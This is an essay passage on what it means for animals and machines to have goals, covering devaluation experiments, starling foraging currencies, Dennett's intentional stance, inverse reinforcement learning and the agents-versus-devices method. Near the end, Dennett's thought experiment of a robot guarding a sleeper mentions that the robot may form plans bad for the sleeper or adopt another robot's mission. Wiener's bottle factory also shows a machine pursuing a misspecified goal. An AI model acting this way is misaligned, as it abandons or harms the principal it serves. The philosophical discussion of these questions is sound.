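An animal may represent its goal without knowing why the goal is worth having. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, objects to the common assumption that every motive aims at some reward. He argues that an agent's *architecture*, the way its internal mechanisms are organised, can produce a motive in certain circumstances without the agent expecting any benefit. Evolution may have favoured the mechanism because such motives tended to help the animal's ancestors, but the animal need not represent that fact.

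Suppose a young bird feels an urge to pull apart any unfamiliar object it finds. It tries its beak, then its feet, and stops once the object is in pieces. It learns a good deal this way about what different things are made of. The bird may represent the object in pieces as its aim, and it may have beliefs about how to get there, but learning is the function of the behaviour, not the bird's aim. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the bird could be acting for a reason, even though the answers to Anscombe's question "What for?" would end with the broken object.

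Sloman's distinction also complicates the use of devaluation. An experimenter can devalue food by making it unpleasant because the food's benefit to the rat is fairly clear. But if a motive does not depend on any expected reward, it may persist after the benefit is removed. The bird might keep dismantling objects in a laboratory where it has nothing left to learn, and this would not show that it had no goal.

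### Goals that combine

The devaluation test requires a rat to combine what it learned about the lever with what it separately learned about the food's current value. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make this ability central to their account. They describe goals as representations that control rational behaviour and that combine with one another and with knowledge of the world. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and also avoid injury will go on practice runs but lengthen them gradually. If they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch.

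Behaviours are harder to combine than goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. The best route in each situation bends towards the small cheese. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route. An agent that handles new combinations like this at the first attempt probably has more than stored routines.

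The form of a representation limits which goals it can express. In *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from reward signals, designers often represent a goal by assigning a numerical reward to each step. The system learns to maximize the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. Abel and Ho recount a proof that some goals cannot be represented this way if each reward depends only on the current step.

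For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The buttons do not affect where it goes, and we want it to press the same colour in both rooms. For red-red to score higher than red-blue, red must earn more than blue in the second room. But for blue-blue to score higher than blue-red, blue must earn more than red in that room. These cannot both be true, so no reward of this kind expresses the goal. A representation that can refer to what the robot did in the first room avoids the problem.

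Different representations can also lead to much the same behaviour. The goals of eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly equivalent, but Abel and Ho point out that the second is easier to plan from, since one can begin by choosing a dish. So even when we have good evidence that an agent represents a goal, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour exactly which one.

### Purposes and reasons

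Butterfill accepts that the rat at the lever acts with a purpose but denies that it acts *for reasons*. He distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from those that happen partly because the agent finds them reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether they can get there in time or whether the driver might see them and wait. They have a purpose but are not aware of what makes running reasonable.

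Butterfill argues that a belief can cause an action without giving the agent a reason for it. In his example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him and believes she is very rich. This drives him to do her favours, although he also believes that rich people are not impressed by favours. Her wealth helps to explain what he does, but it is not his reason for doing it. Butterfill concludes that a belief gives an agent a reason only if the agent sees how it counts in favour of the action.

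Heyes and Dickinson can reject this conclusion because their criteria require the agent to believe that the action will bring about the desired result, and Richard believes that it won't. They still have to explain how a belief and a desire can combine rationally in an animal that cannot recognise that they do. The experiments suggest an answer: the animal's behaviour changes appropriately when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it.

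Butterfill has a better case for saying that awareness makes a difference to some actions. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, while knowing that bad driving will not impress her. He is irrational by his own standards, and we can say this only because he has a view of what counts for and against what he is doing. A rat that keeps pressing for food it dislikes is not, as far as anyone can tell, acting against its own judgement. If this is right, awareness of reasons opens an agent to a further kind of criticism, but an agent can act purposively without that awareness.

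The line between representing a goal and being conscious of oneself may still be less sharp than Butterfill suggests. *Practically Rational Animals* (Hegarty 2025) discusses birds that bend material into hooks. If a bird invents such a tool by reasoning, it has to represent something that does not yet exist and combine this with its goal. Hegarty argues that the best explanation is that the bird also represents itself, though without using concepts. Even if Hegarty is right, not every represented goal would be known. An animal can press a lever for food without inventing anything, and it could represent itself without being able to question what it wants.

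### Whether any cause can count as a representation

The most serious worry about this position is that its requirement may be too easy to satisfy. We can describe almost any state that causes behaviour as representing whatever the behaviour achieves. A determined observer could say that sunflowers turn towards the light because they want it, and that mimosa leaves fold when touched because the plant fears damage. If such descriptions were enough, requiring a represented goal would add nothing to requiring behaviour that fits one.

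Heyes and Dickinson share this worry, and argue that nobody can credibly treat beliefs and desires as real causes without specifying when an explanation in terms of them would be wrong. The devaluation test provides such a condition. Once a rat has come to dislike the food it used to press a lever for, it should press less if it represents its goal, even before pressing has brought it that food again, whereas a rat acting from habit should not. Moderately trained rats do press less and extensively trained rats do not, so the claim that a rat represents its goal could have turned out to be false.

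The thermostat is a weaker case because, although its dial setting may represent a temperature, nothing inside it represents the effect of heating on the room. If someone connected it to a cooler by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely.

Heyes and Dickinson admit that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. They also accept that a belief or desire might cause behaviour that makes no rational sense in light of it, but they doubt that such behaviour could be evidence for that belief or desire. A bee may have an internal map of its surroundings, for example, but it is hard to see how we could tell that the map means anything to the bee unless the bee acts in ways that make sense given what the map shows.

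A simple machine with two memory cells could pass the tests too. One cell records whether pressing a lever has recently produced pellets, the other records whether pellets are currently worth having, and the machine presses only when both read "yes". Heyes and Dickinson could accept that this machine has a very simple belief and desire, or they could ask for more. Dretske would want to know how the cells came to control the lever. Abel and Ho's account suggests asking whether the machine can use the same information for anything else, such as finding another way to get pellets when the lever jams or weighing pellets against some other goal. That requirement seems more useful because experimenters can check it without knowing the machine's history, and because it gives researchers something to look for when they search AI models for internal states that stand for goals.

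## The view that fitting a goal is enough

An ecologist can predict whether a starling will walk or fly for its food without knowing whether anything inside the bird represents energy. On the least demanding account of rational behaviour, the ecologist has left nothing out, because the bird's behaviour only has to fit a goal.

### What choices reveal

Economists have a practical reason to think this way, because they can observe what people buy but not what they want. In 1948 Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumption in terms of *revealed preference*. If a customer buys tea when coffee costs the same, the purchase reveals a preference for tea. The theory applies as long as the customer's choices are consistent.

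Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say this view is often an acceptable approximation, but add that people can fail to get what they want. Someone who misses a train they could easily have caught may not have wanted to miss it.

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, also work from choices. According to Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), economists and psychologists often look at the choices first and then infer what quantity the agent was maximising, while ecologists name the quantity beforehand by asking what would improve the animal's fitness. Ecologists call this quantity a *currency*, and in most foraging models it is the net energy an animal gains per unit of time. Because they choose the currency in advance, their predictions can be wrong even if the animal's choices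 are perfectly consistent.

### When a starling should walk

The starling experiment shows how such a prediction works. To get one item of prey, a bird must either fly for *f* seconds or walk for *w* seconds. Flying uses m_f joules of energy per second, walking uses m_w, and the prey contains S joules. A walking bird gains S joules and spends m_w joules in each of *w* seconds, so its net rate of gain is S/w − m_w. For flying, the net rate is S/f − m_f.

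If starlings maximise net rate, they should be indifferent between walking and flying when these two rates are equal. Solving for *w* gives:

w = 1 / (1/f + (m_w − m_f)/S)

Suppose the prey contains 600 joules, walking uses 2 watts (joules per second), flying uses 12 watts, and a bird has to fly for 20 seconds. The flight uses 240 joules and leaves a net gain of 360, or 18 joules per second. Walking yields the same rate if it takes 30 seconds, since it then uses 60 joules and leaves 540. These values are only illustrative, but 12 watts is realistic for flight. In *Metabolic power mechanical power and efficiency*, two starlings in a wind tunnel used between 10.4 and 14.9 watts, depending on their speed.

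Other currencies lead to different predictions. *Gross rate* does not subtract the energy the bird uses, so a bird that maximised it should be indifferent between a 20-second walk and a 20-second flight. *Efficiency* is the energy gained per joule used, regardless of time. Walking uses a sixth as much energy per second as flying, so a bird that maximised efficiency should be willing to walk for up to 120 seconds to avoid a 20-second flight.

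With the same values, a bird should be indifferent at these walking times:

| Flying time | Net rate | Gross rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 12 s | 10 s | 60 s |
| 20 s | 30 s | 20 s | 120 s |
| 30 s | 60 s | 30 s | 180 s |
| 40 s | 120 s | 40 s | 240 s |

Gross rate and efficiency both predict that doubling the flight doubles the acceptable walk. Net rate predicts that the acceptable walk grows faster than the flight, because long flights use up most of what the bird gains. *To walk or to fly?* tested which currency the birds followed by setting the required flight at 11 values and, at each one, adjusting the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference. Net rate fitted these indifference points better than either alternative, both in the overall pattern and in the numbers.

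But none of the three currencies explained how the birds divided their time between foraging and resting. They foraged for only a fraction of the available time, although foraging more would have gained them more energy. The experimenters suggest that predators may be more dangerous to a foraging bird than to a resting one, but about equally dangerous whether it walks or flies. The danger would then affect whether a bird forages, but not its choice between walking and flying. Alternatively, the birds may have responded to the unusual regularity of the task, since each item of food always took the same effort.

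Kacelnik, who took part in the experiment, has also cautioned that net rate is only a stand-in for fitness, and that researchers picked it partly by looking at what the birds chose. This brings the ecologists' method closer to the economists'. An ecologist may name a currency in advance, but if it fails, they can always point to some other factor, such as predators, that might explain why. The experiment is good evidence that the choice between walking and flying fits the goal of maximising net energy gain, but weaker evidence that the birds are biologically rational.

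### Doing without goals

If a formula with four quantities predicts what a starling does, the study of animals might not need goals inside the animal. The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland defended a view like this in a long-running series of seminars at Oxford. Montefiore and Noble (1989) introduce the resulting debate between three scientists and three philosophers in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*. They put McFarland's chapter first because many working scientists probably take some unspoken version of his view for granted, though some other contributors thought it rather extreme.

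Montefiore took nearly the opposite position, arguing that nobody can explain meaningful language use without talking about intentions. He and Noble illustrate this with the first sentence of their introduction, which states what they intend the book to do. McFarland's doubts are easier to accept if they apply only to animals, since a starling never has to tell anyone what it is trying to achieve.

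The participants also tried to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other kinds by observing it closely, but they did not find a way to do so. Montefiore and Noble say the attempt may have been premature, but they also suggest that intention may not consist in any observable form of behaviour or any particular feedback loop. The group came to think it was more useful to ask why people use such concepts and whether they need them.

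### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who also contributed to the book, agrees with McFarland that an animal need not represent the goals its behaviour serves. But he thinks scientists would lose a great deal if they stopped talking about goals. An observer who takes his intentional stance towards a system works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. An observer who takes the *physical stance* instead predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

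*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses examples from Dennett to show when each stance is useful. Newton's laws predict the curve of a thrown stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

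The third example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It includes a neural network that can play well just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. So a system may be worth describing in terms of a goal even if it doesn't plan.

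In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a newly hatched cuckoo that looks round the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. There is a good reason for this, because the other eggs would hatch into rivals for the foster parents' attention, but the chick surely doesn't know that. Dennett calls such a reason *free-floating*. It explains why the behaviour exists even though nobody, including the chick and its ancestors, has ever thought of it. Natural selection doesn't represent the reason either, since it can favour a trait for one of its effects and not another without representing any of them. Hearts, for example, evolved because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically.

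A free-floating reason is close to what biologists call a function, so it too can differ from the goal that best fits the behaviour. For example, if the chick would push out pebbles as readily as eggs, its behaviour would better fit the goal of emptying the nest.

Looking for the reason behind an evolved trait can lead to discoveries. This is a reply to the objection that the reason adds nothing once we know that chicks that pushed out eggs left more descendants. For example, many animals, from fish to humans, have brain mechanisms that respond strongly to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical line. Dennett recounts Valentino Braitenberg's explanation that, before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, almost nothing looked like this except another animal facing the observer. The mechanism therefore detects, roughly, that someone is looking at you. This would explain why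 a fish turns and prepares to flee when the mechanism responds, which is puzzling if all we know is that it detects symmetry.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should justify the intentional stance on the grounds that talk of wants and beliefs shows what different episodes have in common. An animal that digs on one occasion and climbs on another may both times be doing what it thinks will get it food, and a chemical account of its movements would leave this out. Dennett sometimes appeals instead to our ignorance, since we often do not know the chemical explanation of what an animal does. At other times he seems to think that the stance needs no justification, which allows it to be applied to thermostats and annoys his critics.

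An example in Dennett's essay supports Bennett. A biochemistry textbook describes an enzyme as correcting its own errors, because it makes a mistake only about once in 3,000 times. Nobody thinks the enzyme wants anything, and biochemists expect to explain each step mechanically. Dennett argues that even with a full mechanical explanation, they would need to talk about errors and corrections to keep track of what the mechanism achieves.

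### More than one interpretation

The difficulty with this approach is that several interpretations may work equally well. A frog will catch and swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the frog has made a mistake, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal was accurate and any mistake came later. Dennett holds that when such interpretations are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct. He thinks the same is true of people, and that nobody has special authority over what their own thoughts mean.

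Dennett therefore disagrees with philosophers who think that an agent must itself be able to make mistakes. Hurley, for instance, thought there must be a difference between pursuing one end badly and pursuing another well. For Dennett, this difference exists only relative to an interpretation, although knowing what a creature's abilities evolved for can make some interpretations much better than others.

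The economist Amartya Sen had a similar complaint about revealed preference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he remarked that anyone who chooses consistently will appear to be maximising their own utility, whether they are selfish or altruistic. If "utility" means only whatever a person's choices maximise, we learn nothing about what people care about from the claim that they maximise it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met the same problem in 2000 in their work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. If every action earns a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal. A researcher who asks only which rewards would make the agent's behaviour optimal will therefore always find that zero reward for every action is one answer.

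Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is worse if the agent may also be irrational, so ruling out such trivial answers is not enough. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes.

A person who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win, a very good player who wants to lose, or someone who doesn't care about the result and moves the pieces out of habit. Watching more games does not help, because all three explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. Their result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would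 do in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and rewards that together explain the behaviour can also be used to generate it, so they can hardly be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra instructions can turn a description of the behaviour into an explanation that nobody would accept. One such explanation combines rewards of zero with a planner that ignores them. Another gives the agent a reward of one for doing exactly what it does and zero for anything else.

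A short instruction can also reverse both the rewards and the planner. An agent described as pursuing its goals fairly well is then described as wanting the opposite and being correspondingly bad at getting it. The two explanations are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so we cannot use simplicity to decide which is right.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the trivial ones because it has to describe people's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to state how strongly this affects each person, and why it seems to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. Their result also depends on measuring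 simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. For example, most of us assume that chess players want to win.

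The same problem arises with the starlings that gave up food for early information. They may have wanted food and chosen badly, or wanted information and chosen well. Requiring the agent to represent its goal does not avoid the problem either, as long as the evidence is behavioural. When a rat stops pressing a lever for food that has made it ill, someone could insist that the rat still wants the food and has become worse at getting it. Heyes and Dickinson exclude this interpretation by requiring an animal's beliefs and desires to fit together rationally. That seems a reasonable assumption about rats, but the experiment did not establish it.

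### Agents and devices

Some goal will always fit a system's behaviour, and Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer to this problem. They ask whether describing the system as an *agent*, which pursues a goal, predicts its behaviour better than describing it as a *device*, which responds to each input in a set way.

They compare the two descriptions using Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Before seeing any behaviour, they give each description a probability of one half. They then calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each. The new probability that the system is an agent is the behaviour's probability under the agent description divided by the sum of its probabilities under the two descriptions.

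They test this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and cell contents, and about 280 trillion ways to assign a next move to each combination.

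Suppose the triangle has just moved right and then takes six more steps to the right, all through empty cells. The device description does not specify how the triangle responds to an empty cell, so the first of these steps has probability 1/4. Each step to the right makes another more likely, so the remaining steps have probabilities 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9. Multiplying all six gives 1/84.

Suppose that one balloon lies straight ahead, so that moving right is always the single best move towards it. The observer does not know how reliably the triangle makes good moves. If it wants this balloon, the first good move has a probability of 1/2, and the next five have probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. These multiply to 1/7. Multiplying by the 1/4 chance that it wants this balloon rather than one of the other three gives 1/28. The other balloons can only add to this. The probability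 that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/28) / (1/28 + 1/84) = 0.75. After 20 such steps it would be at least 0.95.

If all four balloons lie straight behind the triangle, every step is a bad move whichever balloon is its goal. The probability of six bad moves in a row is also 1/7, because the observer started with no idea how competent the triangle was. But there are three possible bad moves at each step, so the chance that the triangle makes this particular one all six times is (1/3)⁶, or 1/729. The behaviour then has a probability of 1/5103 under the agent description, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 0.016. The triangle moves in the same way in both cases, and only the positions of the balloons differ.

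The calculation does not fully solve the problem of reversed goals. If the triangle could only move left or right, there would be one bad move at each step. A triangle that wanted a balloon would then be as likely to take six steps away from it as six steps towards it. In the larger grid, the method favours the sensible interpretation because there are more bad moves than good ones.

Orseau and colleagues get plausible results for most of the paths they test. Their method classifies a triangle that runs in circles for 25 steps as almost certainly a device, and does the same for one that turns whenever it meets a wall. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36 still counts as an agent, because the route is difficult and a device would be unlikely to get there at all. The method has no third option for systems that are neither, so it gave a probability of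 0.92 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although neither the device nor the agent description predicted its moves well.

On one path, the triangle first seems to head for one balloon and then turns back towards another. The triangle is almost certainly an agent if the calculation allows agents to change goals occasionally, but the device description does better if agents must keep the same goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

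A more technical difficulty arises if the observer considers every device that a computer program could describe. Such a program could contain a goal and a method for planning how to reach it, so a device description never needs to be much longer than an agent description. To distinguish the two, Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting how long the program takes to run. But the agent description's planning time is not counted, so now almost everything may look like an agent, and they propose giving agents a penalty to compensate. Each adjustment is sensible, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

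The method still improves on the bare claim that behaviour fits a goal, because it can provide evidence against attributing one. A device description may predict the route of the hunting spider Portia, which steers by horizontal lines, just as well as a goal does, but the AlphaGo network would be extremely hard to predict from a short list of responses. Neither conclusion depends on whether the spider or the network represents a goal.

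### Whether the distinction exists

Recent mathematical work casts doubt on whether any method based on behaviour can distinguish agents from everything else. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer tries to explain these responses by describing a world the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The explanation is acceptable if the system's behaviour makes success at some point as likely as possible.

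They show that every system has at least one such explanation, though it may be trivial. If a system never behaves randomly, at least one explanation makes its actual behaviour the single best choice. An observer can construct this explanation by supposing the system believes that any deviation from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of success. For example, a traffic light on a timer could "believe" that it will fail permanently unless it turns red after exactly 60 seconds. Since this works for every system without randomness, having a goal that uniquely picks out its behaviour cannot be what makes a system an agent.

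McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of no-go theorem and present it as a challenge to *Agents and Devices*. Their more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

The two approaches are less opposed than this suggests. Orseau and colleagues know what the grid looks like and consider only four goals, whereas the theorem lets the observer invent both the goal and the world the system believes in. None of those four goals is to take six steps to the right for its own sake. If one were, a triangle moving away from every balloon could easily count as an agent. The theorem is therefore compatible with the calculation, but it shows that the result depends on which goals and beliefs the observer is willing to consider.

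An observer also has to infer an agent's goals and beliefs together. In a case adapted from McGregor and colleagues, a contestant wants to win a prize but has no use for a second one. They have a 90% chance of winning in the first round, but nobody tells them the result. In the second round, option A wins only if they won the first round, and option B wins only if they lost it. The contestant should choose B, because A could only bring them a second prize. An observer who thought the contestant wanted as many prizes as possible would wrongly conclude from this choice that they believed they had probably lost the first round.

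McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which explanations are better than others. They doubt it is ever useful to say that a system believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that comparing explanations will involve the limits on what real agents can remember and compute, but they have only begun to study these limits.

The framework also does not distinguish between different ways of representing the same fact. It treats the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar as the same as the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both are true in the same circumstances and so justify the same actions. But a person who had to work out the square root would take longer to share out the biscuits and might get the number wrong. McGregor and colleagues think a theory that explains such delays and errors would have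 to take account of how the agent processes information, which its ideal behaviour alone does not determine.

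## The view that a programmed goal belongs to the programmer

When a driver types a destination into a route planner, the planner stores it and uses it to work out a route. By some standards, the planner represents a goal, but most people would say only the driver wants to get there. If the route ends at a flooded road, the driver misses an appointment, but nothing has gone wrong for the planner. Some engineers and philosophers think all programmed goals are like this, however clever the machine is.

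### What people put into machines

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do.

Lovelace meant that a person had to supply the engine's method, even though its answers might be new to everyone. For example, astronomers had published several sets of about 295 numbers describing the moon's motion, and the sets fully agreed on only about a third of the numbers. She thought the engine could eliminate errors in such calculations.

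Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought that this description no longer fit learning machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses programs that play checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up advantages such as captured pieces and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also analyses earlier games to find which weights correlate best with winning, then uses them in the next games.

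Suppose a program starts with a weight of 5 for each captured piece and 1 for each unit of mobility. It will prefer a move that captures a piece, which scores 5, to one that gains two units of mobility, which scores 2. If learning raises the weight on mobility to 3, the second move scores 6 and the program will prefer it instead. The programmer did not choose this new preference and may not understand the reason for it.

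Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, though they were still clumsy at finishing a game. He concluded that designers can lose track of a machine's "real tactical intentions". They may eventually work these out, but the machine may have finished its task by then.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

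The two men disagreed less about goals than this suggests. A programmer can lose track of a program's tactics and still be the one who gave it the goal of winning. Wiener wrote of "the purpose put into the machine" and warned that it might not be the purpose we really want. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. The owner specified that goal but never wanted as many bottles as possible. So even in a simple case, a machine's behaviour can fit a goal that nobody has.

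Samuel (1981) held to his earlier view. Commenting on a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had been less worried, he quoted with approval its claim that the dangers of machines do not come from "an independent will". He considered this conclusion still valid, even though computers had become far more complex.

### Original and derived meaning

The philosopher John Searle gave a different reason for denying that programs have goals. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because the shopper uses it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The shopper's thought that they need milk seems to be about milk without anyone having to use or interpret it, so its intentionality is *original*. Searle held that a computer's states have meaning only in the minds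 of the people who program and use it.

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, but the man understands none of them. Searle then put the room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's legs. The man does not know that he is moving a leg or where the robot is heading, and Searle inferred that the robot has no goals or beliefs.

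One reply is that the man is only part of the robot, and a single nerve cell does not know where a person is walking either. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the instructions, do the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. This answer works well for language but less well for goals, because a robot that has found its way across a room has done more than produce symbols.

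Searle allowed that people might build a thinking machine if they could reproduce the causal powers of the brain, but he denied that running a program could be enough. If he was right, a program that came about by accident would lack goals just as much as one that Samuel wrote, so the programmer's authorship does not matter.

Fred Dretske, who also thought that learning lets an inner state's meaning shape behaviour, gave more weight to authorship. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argued that symbols are information only if they have relevance for whatever manipulates them. A negative balance in a bank's computer, for instance, matters to the account holder but not to the computer.

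He also distinguished between the functions that people assign to things and those that an organism's states have independently of anyone's purposes. Dennett recounts his example of a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. We call this a false alarm because the bell is supposed to ring only when someone presses the button. It is supposed to do that because people want it to, so this is an *assigned function*.

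Dennett's example of a soft-drink machine shows how little an assigned function may depend on the device itself. The machine is built to accept American quarters, but it also accepts some Panamanian quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same blanks. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine to take the local coins, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

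### Agents that generate their own goals

Researchers who design software agents sometimes distinguish systems that generate their own goals from those that don't. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, count almost anything as an agent if it serves someone's goal. A table becomes a person's agent when they rest a computer on it, and a robot that rivets panels onto a hull is an agent too. An *autonomous* agent also has motivations from which it generates goals. Greed, for example, does not specify a particular outcome, but it can produce a specific goal, such as robbing a bank.

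In their model, an agent has a store of possible goals and a set of motivations, each with a strength that may vary. It adopts the goals that would best serve its motivations. Suppose a cleaning robot has motivations to stay charged and to keep the floor clean. As its battery runs down, the strength of the first rises from 2 to 9 while the second stays at 5, so the robot adopts the goal of reaching the charger without anyone telling it to recharge at that moment.

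But somebody gave the robot that motivation. Luck and d'Inverno treat motivations as innate and use them to stop a regress, since no goal could ever begin if every agent got its goals from another agent. This gives a clear definition but does not show that the robot's goals are its own. Samuel could say that the robot's intention to recharge also derives from the programmer's intentions. But a fox did not choose to get hungry either. If unchosen motivations make the robot's goals somebody else's, we need to explain why catching a rabbit is the fox's own goal.

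The model also suggests a practical sign of whether a goal belongs to an agent, which is how others get the agent to adopt it. Luck and d'Inverno hold that getting an autonomous agent to adopt a goal requires negotiation or persuasion, whereas a person can get a table to support a computer by putting the computer on it. By this standard the cleaning robot is a borderline case, since its owner can presumably just press a button.

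### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule that will wake its occupant in 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, and the sleeper cannot count on distant descendants to provide them. The sleeper could install it at a site with plenty of water and sunlight, but somebody might build a motorway there. So the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy.

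The sleeper cannot direct the robot, so it has to form its own plans as circumstances change. Other people may have had the same idea, and the robot would then have to compete with their robots for fuel or judge whether an alliance is worth the risk. It works out subsidiary goals from its ultimate goal of preserving the sleeper, and some of these could take a century to achieve. It needs to monitor its own internal states to do all this, and Dennett expects it could also report them and comment on what they mean.

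Some of the robot's plans may be bad for the sleeper, despite the designers' best efforts. Another robot might even convince it to give up its mission and adopt the other robot's instead.

If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's goals are derived from the sleeper's, however independently it acts. Dennett argues that anyone who accepts this must say the same about people. He relies on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, built by natural selection to carry genes into the future. On this view, people are related to their genes much as the robot is related to the sleeper, even though people can pursue goals other than spreading their genes, as they do when they use contraception.

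Dennett thinks that human goals are real but derived, and he does not attribute original goals to robots either. In his view, if anything deserves to be called original, it is natural selection, which represents nothing. He therefore accepts something close to the alternative that Samuel considered absurd.

Unlike the sleeper, who wants to survive, genes want nothing. If a derived goal is one that a system has only because of somebody's purposes, our goals are not derived, because nobody had purposes for us. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight, but holds that a trait can still be *for* the effect that selection favoured. That gives our traits functions, but these need not be our goals. Selection may explain why people enjoy sugar, but someone eating cake isn't necessarily trying to spread their genes.

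The word "derived" is also ambiguous. *Symbols, Computation* (2012) distinguishes intentionality that is causally derived from something else from intentionality that depends on it conceptually. A child's belief may be causally derived from a teacher, but it is still the child's belief. The word on the shopping list has the stronger, conceptual kind of dependence on people, because saying that it means milk says something about how people use or understand it.

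Natural selection shows at most that our goals are causally derived. Someone who denies that machines have their own goals could accept this and still insist that a machine's goals are derived in the stronger sense. That seems right for the soft-drink machine, but it is much less plausible for the robot once it has joined another robot's project, because nothing the sleeper wants would explain what the robot is doing.

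### Whether selection designs as a programmer does

Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was surprised that philosophers dismissed his suggestion that our intentionality is derived from natural selection, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that Dennett misunderstood how natural selection works. Our intentionality can be derived from selection only if selection at least helps to explain it, and some philosophers of biology doubt that selection explains why organisms have the traits they have.

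Suppose a mutation gives an animal's daughter unusually sharp eyes, which her brother lacks. The brother dies young, and the daughter passes her sharp eyes to her own child. The philosopher Elliott Sober would say that the child has sharp eyes because it inherited the mutation, and that its uncle's death is irrelevant. On this view, selection removes individuals but does not explain the traits of those that remain.

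Others reply that selection over many generations does more than remove individuals. Nanay himself has argued that selection can help explain traits when resources are limited. If food was scarce, for instance, the uncle's death may have helped the mother survive to have a child. Nanay's first objection is therefore only that Dennett's argument depends on a disputed claim.

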